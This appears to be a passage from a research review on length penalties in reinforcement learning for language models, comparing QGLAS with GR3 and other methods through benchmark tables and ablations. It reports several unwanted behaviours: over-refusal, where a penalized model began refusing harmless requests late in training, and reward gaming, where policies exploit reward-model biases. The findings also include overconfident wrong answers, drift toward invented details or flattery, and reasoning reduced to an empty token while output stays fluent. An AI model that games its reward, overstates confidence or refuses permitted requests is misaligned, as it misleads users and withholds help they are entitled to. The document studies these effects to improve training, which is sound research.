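| D | 0.53 | −0.035 | 0.61 | +0.025 |

The bonus raises the average from 0.565 to 0.585. B's reward has not changed, but its margin is now negative, so training makes B less likely even though its quality is above average. Training now reinforces D, the worst of the four, most strongly. The margin of any answer without a bonus turns negative, as B's did, if it was originally positive but smaller than the group's average bonus.

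Graded rewards are vulnerable to a length bonus because they often lie close together. With binary rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, by contrast, each correct answer scores 0.5 above the group average, and a bonus of 0.08 for one of the wrong answers lowers that margin only to 0.48.

Weng and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen by applying GR3 with $\alpha = 0.3$ to answers saved during training. The rewards came from a learned reward model, a judge model that checked each answer against a rubric, or a judge model that gave an overall score. They then made the same rewards binary in four ways, for example by giving 1 to the top half of each group and 0 to the rest, and applied GR3 again.

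| Source of the reward | Reversed advantages, graded rewards | Reversed advantages, binary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge's overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Since the answers and their lengths stayed the same, the difference must come from the form of the rewards. However, the measurement does not establish that reversals do harm, and the rate was lowest for the learned reward model, which Weng and colleagues used in most of their training experiments.

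Binary rewards offer less protection when the penalty is strong. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described sign reversal in mathematics training. In its example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The group's average is 0.255, so the advantage of the longest correct answer falls from +1 to −0.17. *DRPO* normalizes length rewards among correct answers only, so the learning signal for a long correct answer gets weaker but never becomes negative.

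Another way to put quality first is to give the length reward only for correct answers, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did in *GDPO*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to stay within 4,000 tokens, using an algorithm that normalizes each reward separately. When the length reward didn't depend on correctness, halving its weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training.

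These methods, like the one by Peng and colleagues, need a clear line between right and wrong answers, which chat rewards don't provide. QGLAS uses the group's average quality instead.

### How QGLAS works

Let $A_i$ be the advantage of answer $i$, computed from quality rewards alone. QGLAS changes it to

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda\, h_i$$

where $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the answer's length, and $\lambda$ is the same for the whole group.

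QGLAS adds the bonus after the algorithm has subtracted the average reward, so a bonus for one answer doesn't change the advantages of the others. Only answers with a positive $A_i$ can receive it, so a poor answer gets no bonus for being short. The adjustment never lowers an advantage, so a good answer isn't penalized for being long. As a result, $\tilde A_i$ always has the same sign as $A_i$.

For an answer with a positive advantage, the length term is

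$$h_i = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_+ - \ell_i}{\bar\ell_+},\; 0,\; c\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell_+$ is the average length of the answers with positive advantages. Weng and colleagues set $c = 0.5$. An answer 10% shorter than this average therefore gets $h_i = 0.2$, and one at least 50% shorter gets 1. Fewer than 1% of the answers that earned a bonus exceeded this cap.

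The strength $\lambda$ adapts to the rewards in each group:

$$\lambda = s_{\mathrm{all}}\left[\beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s_{\mathrm{all}}}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and $s_+$ is the gap between the best and worst rewards among answers with positive advantages. The ratio $s_+/s_{\mathrm{all}}$ cannot exceed 1. With the main settings, $\beta_{\min} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.6$, the formula becomes $0.6\,s_{\mathrm{all}} - 0.3\,s_+$, so brevity counts for more when the good answers are nearly equal in quality. If the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, QGLAS divides $\lambda$ by it too, but Weng and colleagues turned that division off.

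In the example above, $s_{\mathrm{all}}$ is 0.055 and $s_+$ is 0.02, so $\lambda$ is 0.027. If A has 1,200 tokens and B has 800, B is 20% shorter than their average. B's advantage rises from 0.015 to about 0.026. The other three advantages do not change, and D gets no bonus however short it is.

If A had 1,600 tokens and B only 400, B would receive the full 0.027 and rank above A. QGLAS allows such changes of order among good answers. With the learned reward model, it changed the order of 3.5% of pairs during training. The rate was 12.3% among the 20% of pairs with the smallest difference in advantage and zero among the 20% with the largest.

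QGLAS applies no length pressure when all answers in a group have the same reward, because none has a positive advantage. GR3, by contrast, has to discard groups in which every answer earns the top reward to avoid optimizing length alone. But QGLAS, like NVIDIA's Group Relative Length Control, has no minimum length at which it stops favoring shorter answers.

### Comparison with GR3 and Group Relative Length Control

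Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They used GSPO, the variant of GRPO that clips whole answers, for 1,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt. The 13,000 prompts ask for writing, help with decisions and careful instruction following, and come from an earlier paper, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A learned reward model scored the answers.

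For each method, they chose a strength that shortened responses by about 30% compared with training on quality alone. They then calculated how much of the quality gain survived:

$$\text{gain kept} = \frac{S_{\mathrm{method}} - S_{\mathrm{start}}}{S_{\mathrm{quality\ only}} - S_{\mathrm{start}}}$$

Each $S$ is an average over IFBench, which tests precise instructions, and two parts of Arena-Hard-v2, which GPT-4.1 judges.

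| Model and training | IFBench | Hard Prompts | Creative Writing | Average | Mean tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 3,792 | – |
| Quality only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR3 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| Group Relative Length Control | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
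| GLM-4.7-Flash, starting model | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 6,571 | – |
| Quality only | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 60.3 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 55.1 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| Group Relative Length Control | 37.3 | 49.2 | 77.9 | 54.8 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

QGLAS kept almost the whole gain, while the rival methods lost between a quarter and a third of it. Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B three times with each method, using different random seeds, and QGLAS's average score was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher than either rival's every time. GPT-4.1 also preferred QGLAS's answers in every direct comparison, and a second judge model ranked the methods in the same order. The researchers trained the larger model only once with each method, because each run needed more than three times as much computing. QGLAS also led there, by about 5 points,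 but that result is less certain. The 102.0% figure does not mean that QGLAS improved on quality-only training, because the difference in score is 0.24 points, less than the usual variation between seeds.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Creative Writing accounts for more than 90% of Qwen3-4B's net gain. On Hard Prompts, QGLAS and Group Relative Length Control kept similar shares of the gain (88% and 83%), while GR3 kept only 27%.

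Training on quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score by 12.9 points, and QGLAS lowered it by another 1.1. Because the formula uses the quality-only model as its baseline, a model can keep 98% of the gain and still follow precise instructions much worse than it did before training.

The token counts include the model's reasoning, so they do not show how much the text users read shrank. Training for quality alone lengthened responses by only about 10%, while QGLAS made them 25% shorter than the starting models' responses. The experiment therefore tests shortening responses well below their original length more than it tests removing text that training added.

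### Were the rivals at their best?

Weng and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, trying six strengths of GR3 and five of Group Relative Length Control on Qwen3-4B. QGLAS kept more quality at every comparable degree of shortening. At stronger settings, though, it lost some of the gain, keeping 91% with responses 35% shorter and 74% with responses 46% shorter.

Weng and colleagues also tested the rival methods under conditions that differed from those they were designed for. In chat, Li and colleagues trained GR3 with rewards that made the length pressure grow as answers surpassed the reference answers. Weng and colleagues scored answers relative to their group's median, which keeps typical rewards near 0.5 throughout training, so the pressure cannot grow in this way.

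Weng and colleagues used a GR3 coefficient of 0.3, more than 200 times the 0.00133 that Li and colleagues chose for chat. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the rewards have different scales and Weng and colleagues did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. But GR3 did not reduce quality in Li and colleagues' own chat experiments. Weng and colleagues' results are good evidence against the version of GR3 they tested, but weaker evidence that GR3 necessarily reduces quality.

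The settings for Group Relative Length Control were closer to the original. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses coefficients of 0.5 on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, which is an eighth of the scale's range. Weng and colleagues used 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a somewhat stronger setting at a fifth of the range.

### Do reversed signs explain the difference?

Weng and colleagues tested this by retraining Qwen3-4B with GR3 and correcting only the advantages whose sign GR3 had reversed. Without the correction, the model kept 75.5% of the gain. Setting these advantages to zero raised that share to 86.8%, restoring their original sign but keeping GR3's magnitude raised it to 83.6%, and restoring the original advantages raised it to 80.0%. Responses were 31 to 33% shorter in all of these runs.

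Sign reversals therefore seem to do some harm, but even the best correction closed less than half of the gap to QGLAS. Oddly, ignoring the affected answers worked better than restoring their original advantages. Such answers are usually close to the group's average, so their scores may be mostly noise. The difference could also be due to chance, since the three corrections differ by at most 0.8 points in average score and Weng and colleagues used several seeds only for the main comparison.

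They also removed parts of QGLAS one at a time. They adjusted the strength in the versions without one or more of the rules so that each shortened answers by a similar amount. The rates of sign reversal come from stored answers.

| Version of QGLAS | Reversed advantages | Gain kept | Shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 102.0% | 32.4% |
| Bonus added to the reward | 0.99% | 87.9% | 32.5% |
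| Long good answers also lose points | 2.71% | 83.4% | 33.9% |
| Poor answers can also earn the bonus | 3.80% | 74.6% | 33.5% |
| None of the three rules | – | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| $s_+$ fixed at its average | 0% | 88.9% | 29.8% |
| $s_{\mathrm{all}}$ fixed at its average | 0% | 84.7% | 29.6% |
| $\lambda$ fixed at its average | 0% | 82.0% | 30.2% |

When a single rule is missing, versions that reverse more signs lose more of the gain. But the version with a constant $\lambda$ reverses no signs and still loses 20 percentage points of the gain, more than the version that adds the bonus to the reward. Adapting $\lambda$ to each group evidently matters about as much as preventing sign reversals.

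There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the sign is decisive. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, adding the bonus to the reward instead of the advantage only subtracts the group's average bonus from every advantage. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, subtracting the same amount from all answers to a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to one and encouraging every answer equally makes none of them more likely.

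GSPO differs because it divides each answer's contribution by its length, so raising all advantages equally favors short answers. QGLAS's bonuses raise the average advantage above zero, so this side effect probably causes part of the shortening. In the ablation, adding the bonus to the reward at the same strength shortened responses by 25.0% instead of 32.4%, which is consistent with this explanation.

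The side effect cannot explain all the results. With a weaker setting that shortened responses by 25.5%, the complete method kept 110% of the gain, compared with 94% for the version that adds the bonus to the reward. This may be because a real update uses only 16 answers per prompt and can differ considerably from the expected update.

### Dependence on the quality reward

QGLAS preserves the reward model's judgments, including its mistakes. If a reward model underrates an answer because it is short, the answer's advantage may be negative, and QGLAS then cannot give it a bonus. An overrated long answer keeps its full advantage. Weng and colleagues accept this limit and treat a faulty quality reward as a separate problem. The method would therefore be a poor remedy for reward models like those Singhal and colleagues studied, which scored answers largely by length.

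The choice of reward strongly affected the results in Weng and colleagues' experiments. When Qwen3-4B trained on quality alone, using the rubric or the judge's overall score, its IFBench score rose to about 33 instead of falling, but its Creative Writing score improved much less. With both rewards, QGLAS kept 99.4% of the average gain and shortened responses by 28 to 29% without any change to its settings. The team did not train the rival methods on these rewards, although GR3 reversed signs most often under them.

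GPT-4.1, which judged two of the three benchmarks, may also favor longer responses. After a statistical correction for length, quality-only training improves Qwen3-4B's score on Hard Prompts by 1.6 points instead of 5.4. QGLAS still leads, with 17.3 points against 16.9 for Group Relative Length Control and 14.1 for GR3.

None of the three benchmarks measures whether the facts in an answer are correct or whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. These are serious omissions, because *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a strong length penalty made a model less accurate on trivia questions and more confident in its answers.

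## What answers lose when length is penalized

Most of the experiments so far judged answers by an overall score. A shorter answer can keep the same score and still lose something a reader needs, such as a correct fact, a warning that the model is unsure, a clear sentence or a step in an argument. Two experiments from 2026 measured such losses in small models trained with GRPO and a fixed penalty per token. There is less evidence on missing content, and some of it comes from prompting models to be brief rather than training them to be.

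### More confident but less accurate

The first experiment comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback and subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score $R$:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With $\lambda = 8$, an answer loses 2 points for an extra 25 tokens. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and trained four models with different random seeds at each setting.

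They then tested the models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, where the model picks one of several given answers, and TriviaQA, where it writes its own. For TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
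| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, computed within bands of similar confidence. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the model's confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

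Training with GRPO but no length penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the harm. At $\lambda = 8$, accuracy fell by 15 points, stated confidence rose by 4, and confidence became a less reliable sign of which answers were correct. Most of the overconfidence therefore came from the drop in accuracy. MMLU scores did not change, which suggests that the model had not become less capable overall, although MMLU covers different knowledge from the test on which accuracy fell.

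The table's calibration error of 0.41 at $\lambda = 8$ is inconsistent with its other figures. Calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.43 at that setting. The measures probably cover slightly different sets of answers, for example because some replies contained no readable probability. If the penalized models also broke the requested format more often, part of the drop in accuracy would come from formatting failures, not lost knowledge.

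### How far the result generalizes

The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single judge model graded all the TriviaQA answers. The loss of accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the four runs give a 95% interval for accuracy from 29% to 52%.

How much answers lose depends on the strength of the penalty. Unpenalized training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training. The weaker penalty removed this growth and left answers slightly below their starting length. Accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, which is within the margin of error. The clear damage appeared at $\lambda = 8$, which pushed answers 11% below their starting length. A developer who only wants to stop answers from growing may therefore lose little, though four runs per setting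 are too few to rule out a small effect.

The values of $\lambda$ don't transfer to other projects either, because the effect of a deduction depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. A fixed deduction per token is also the crudest available penalty. A gentler method such as QGLAS might avoid this problem, but its benchmarks did not test factual recall.

### How penalizing length can strengthen another bias

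Lamparth and colleagues attribute their result to what they call reward bias substitution. A reward model usually has several biases. If a developer stops one of them from raising the score, training still pushes the policy towards high scores, and the policy may reach them by exploiting a bias that the developer didn't address.

Length penalties probably make answers express less doubt. In earlier studies, reward models scored the same answer higher when it stated more confidence, and sometimes preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one. Another study found that models write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. At $\lambda = 8$, a 20-token sentence admitting doubt incurs a length penalty of 1.6 points and may also lower the reward model's score.

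This account is plausible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. The researchers did not count hedges or check whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The account also explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. A TriviaQA answer is only a few words long, so it has few qualifications to cut, and cutting them would not make a right answer wrong. Something else in the training must have made the model worse at producing facts.

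The reward model is one possible reason. In an audit, other researchers examined 17 traits and found 10 that it rewarded but a stronger judge model disfavored. These included a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. Training may have pushed the policy towards such inventions, but nobody has tested this.

The side effect can also be excessive caution, almost the opposite of overconfidence. When Miao and colleagues applied Singhal and colleagues' penalty to PPO, the model drifted into refusing harmless requests late in training. They gave examples but did not compare how often this happened with an unpenalized model. The evidence is therefore weak, but it suggests that one cannot predict the side effect from the penalty alone.

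A length penalty could also favour flattery by accident, since flattery tends to come with short answers. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. However, when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably linked to length. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer when a user objected.

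### Why scores on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers often check a corrected reward by applying it to a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues use a simple example to prove that no score computed this way distinguishes a successful correction from a harmful one.

Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, each on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer then removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three traits are unrelated. In the answers that the starting model writes, they may be correlated. If the traits follow a normal distribution, removing length changes the trained policy's average confidence $C$ and quality $Q$ by

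$$\Delta C = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

The correction raises quality by $0.5/\beta$ if the model's longer answers tend to be worse ($\rho_{LQ} = -0.5$), and lowers it by the same amount if they tend to be better ($\rho_{LQ} = 0.5$). If longer answers tend to be less confident, the correction makes the policy more confident, even though the reward for confidence has not changed. The test set and both versions of the reward are identical in all of these cases, so every score computed from them is identical too, even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer.

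The proof shows that scores on fixed answers can't predict what training will do. It does not show that a penalty on one bias must strengthen another, although the theory's name suggests this. The formal definition of bias substitution counts any change in another bias, including a reduction, as long as quality does not improve. In the paper's example of harmful substitution, the second bias becomes weaker.

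There is an exception when the test answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, because one can then reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

A test of two published corrections on five reward models shows the same gap. One correction cut the correlation between reward and length across a whole set of AlpacaEval answers from 0.32 to 0.04 on average. But the correlation within each prompt is what matters when a model chooses among answers, and its average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. These corrections were applied to the reward model, not to the policy's training, but a length penalty tuned on a fixed dataset has the same problem.

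The remedy is to train the policy and then measure several traits of its own answers, not just their length. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena already use the trained model's answers, so the proof does not apply to them. But they report only which answer the judge or voter preferred, so a fall in factual accuracy can go unnoticed if the judge does not check facts.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing weaker versions of a correction that has lowered quality. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong, but if none helps, length probably contained useful information. In their experiment, the weaker penalty did not raise TriviaQA accuracy above the unpenalized level, but two strengths are too few to show which explanation is right.

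### What thirty published remedies measured

The same researchers reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference training, including SimPO, SamPO and R-DPO. They sorted them by what the evidence says about the trained model's answers:

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the effect on other biases is largely unmeasured | 12 |
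| The effect on quality cannot be isolated | 13 |

None of the 30 papers reports enough to show that a bias disappeared without moving elsewhere, and none measures the confidence of the trained model's answers. Many of these remedies may still work as intended.

The evidence of lower quality is uneven. For two of the five works, it comes from tests that the reviewers, Lamparth and colleagues, ran themselves. For R-DPO, it comes from summaries of Reddit posts, where the win rate at one setting fell from about 56% to 45% when Park and colleagues added the length term. Park and colleagues called the change insignificant, but the reviewers disagree. With 256 comparisons per model, the drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports the reviewers. It is less clear that the summaries got worse, because GPT-4, which judged them, tends to favor longer answers.

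### Compressed wording

A model can also save tokens by keeping the content and compressing the language. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, designed a task in which this was almost the only way to write less. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a record of an event, with labels for who did what to whom, and asked for one English sentence. A program checked that every phrase in the record appeared in the sentence, word for word and in the right role. Both "He mailed the kids a book" and the slightly longer "He mailed a book to the kids" counted as correct.

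A correct, properly formatted sentence earned 1 point, minus $\lambda$ for each token. The researchers trained with GRPO at $\lambda = 0$, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty and with three random seeds. They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, because that would inflate tiny differences in length.

Two of the constructions in training contained an optional "that", as in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". Without a KL penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in both, even at the smallest $\lambda$. People sometimes include the word, especially when what follows is hard to predict, and it often helps the reader. Without it, someone who reads "knew the answer" may take the phrase as complete and have to reinterpret it on reaching "was wrong".

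Runs without either penalty also developed strong habits, but the preferred form varied by seed, and the short form appeared anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Training alone was therefore enough to make the wording rigid, and the length penalty determined which form became the habit.

A KL penalty made the change more gradual. For two equally correct sentences that differ by $\Delta$ tokens, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of the shorter one by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used here and a difference of one token, the factor is 1.3 at $\lambda = 0.01$, 2.1 at 0.03 and 12 at 0.1, so a small penalty leaves both forms in use.

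The researchers also tested constructions not in the training data by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the short and long versions.

| Short form | Long form | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| sure the door was locked | sure that the door was locked | Shift to the short form |
| so we could follow | so that we could follow | Shift to the short form |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Shift only without a KL penalty |
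| a branch hit it | it was hit by a branch | No shift |
| to catch the train | in order to catch the train | No shift |
| all the cookies | all of the cookies | Short form already dominant before training |

The model's habit of dropping "that" spread to new contexts, but the model showed little sign of a general preference for dense language. It did not learn to shorten "in order to", even though doing so would have saved two tokens, more than dropping "that". The result shows that a length penalty can unintentionally change grammar. However, the model is small, the task is artificial, and the researchers measured wording but not how well people understood it.

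### Dense language in frontier models

Clark and colleagues connect this experiment to a wider complaint that text from recent models has become hard to read. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or nearly leading models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5, and from some smaller open models. They looked for features that slow readers down, such as rare word pairs, long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs for human actions.

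To separate wording from content, researchers used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, then compared the result with the original. Rare word pairs were more frequent in almost all the leading models' originals than in these paraphrases. Most models' originals also had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects and more relative clauses without "that", but fewer relative clauses with it. Translation tends to make any text plainer, which could explain part of this difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because text from the Llama models and from the version of Olmo not trained for chat changed much less.

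The comparison with human writing is less reliable, because for several features the only human baseline was a set of essays by American school students. Even good school essays are probably plainer than much adult prose.

To explain the difficult features, Clark and colleagues propose that training on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results rewards models for packing information into few tokens, while nobody checks whether a person can follow the text. In the Olmo family, these features became more common from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model, which fits this explanation. But these versions differ in much besides pressure on length, and the researchers could not observe how the leading models were trained. Their small experiment shows that a length penalty can produce one of the features, but not that length penalties produced them in Claude or GPT.

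The hypothesis is compatible with the fact that many chatbots still write too much, because a model can include unnecessary points and also phrase each of them too densely. Dense wording is not an unavoidable result of progress, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

### When the reasoning disappears

Overall scores and measures of style don't show which facts, steps or caveats a model has stopped including. The most direct evidence comes from the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, on models that predict what a shopper will search for next. Each model reads the shopper's recent clicks and purchases, writes out reasoning and proposes a query. A judge model scored the queries separately on their basis in the shopper's behaviour, their logic and their language.

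| Training | Query quality | Median reasoning tokens | Basis in behaviour | Logic | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Quality reward only | 73.2% | 62 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 0 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Penalty on good queries only, above a set length | 74.0% | 42 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Under the fixed penalty, the model eventually stopped reasoning almost entirely. Its queries read better than those from training on quality alone but were much less relevant to the shopper, so judging them by fluency would have made the training look successful. The damage came late in the run. Earlier, when the median length had already fallen to 6 tokens, quality was still 72.8%, almost the level reached without a penalty.

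For a time, the reasoning consisted of a single token, and the developers checked whether the model had encoded useful information in it. Deleting the token lowered query quality by 11 points, but replacing it with the token from another example made almost no difference. It served as a signal to begin the query and carried no content.

In a separate test, the developers gave the model ready-made reasoning and measured how closely its query overlapped with the one the shopper had actually entered. The overlap was 0.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with either a short summary of the relevant behaviour or the full five-part reasoning. Most of the reasoning could therefore be cut without reducing the overlap, as long as the evidence from the shopper's behaviour was kept. Full reasoning helped far more when that behaviour pointed in several directions (an increase of 0.09) than when it contained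 a clear signal (0.02).

These results come from a specialized task in which users see only a short query. They show that an answer can lose the support for its claims and still read well, but they don't measure how often a chatbot drops a warning about a medicine or an exception to a legal rule.

### Stopping early and leaving things out

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a penalty can remove steps. If every token is penalized, a model may score higher by giving up than by finishing. Suppose another 4,000 tokens of work would raise its chance of a correct answer, worth 1 point, by 30 percentage points. At 0.0001 points per token, the penalty for that work is 0.4 points and the average gain is 0.3, so training favours stopping. The paper suggests discounting instead, which makes a reward worth slightly less the later it arrives. An answer that earns nothing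 then gains nothing by being short, for the same reason as under GR3. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, but it fits the drop in R-DPO's scores on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Answers can also improve when length is penalized. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B became both more accurate and more concise when trained to judge whether stories contain a plot hole, a task with a yes-or-no result. The researchers gave no reward to answers that hit the length limit and deducted up to half a point from the rest in proportion to length. They expect quality and length to be harder to balance in long-form writing, which makes sense, because many sentences can be cut without changing a verdict but not without damaging a chapter.

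For open-ended answers, the studies that Lamparth and colleagues collected give some indirect evidence. In one from 2023, Wu and colleagues trained a model with PPO and separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and scored lower for accuracy and completeness. Another, from 2026, trained a model using GRPO with a detailed scoring rubric and no length penalty. Independent judges rated its answers about one point more complete than the starting model's on a seven-point scale, but less accurate, less relevant and worse overall. Extra length thus seems to improve completeness more often than other qualities, and readers may or may not want longer answers for that reason.

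Some prompts need a long answer. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of removing length bias from a reward model on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. Both more than doubled the reward model's error rate there. Training a policy on such a reward would do little to preserve the extra detail, although the experiment did not establish which details mattered.

### Asking for brevity in the prompt

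More is known about what happens when a prompt asks for a short answer. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions in English, French and Spanish. Some questions were based on satirical articles or misleading posts. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good answer had to reject the premise, because no such plan existed.

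The researchers varied only the system prompt. Some versions were neutral and others asked for a brief answer, with several phrasings of each so that no single wording could determine the result. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was acceptable. Requests for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that a proper rebuttal takes more words than a brief answer allows, because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and supply the correct information. That may be part of the reason, but the model could have rejected the premise briefly by saying "There is no such plan." A request for a short answer may also imply that a simple answer exists, which would make the model more likely to accept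 the premise. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-6 Astra's MA-Bench score dropped under a word limit, which suggests that limiting length can also remove content from answers when nobody is trying to mislead the model.

In both these findings and the TriviaQA result, pressure to be brief came with more false statements, but the causes differ. *Phare* compares the same model under two instructions, and deleting the request for brevity removes its effect. The models in the TriviaQA test received the same kind of question and differed only in their training, so the loss came from training and a user could not undo it by asking for a longer answer. Prompting experiments can suggest which mistakes to look for after training with a length penalty, such as uncorrected false premises, but they can't show how often such training causes them.
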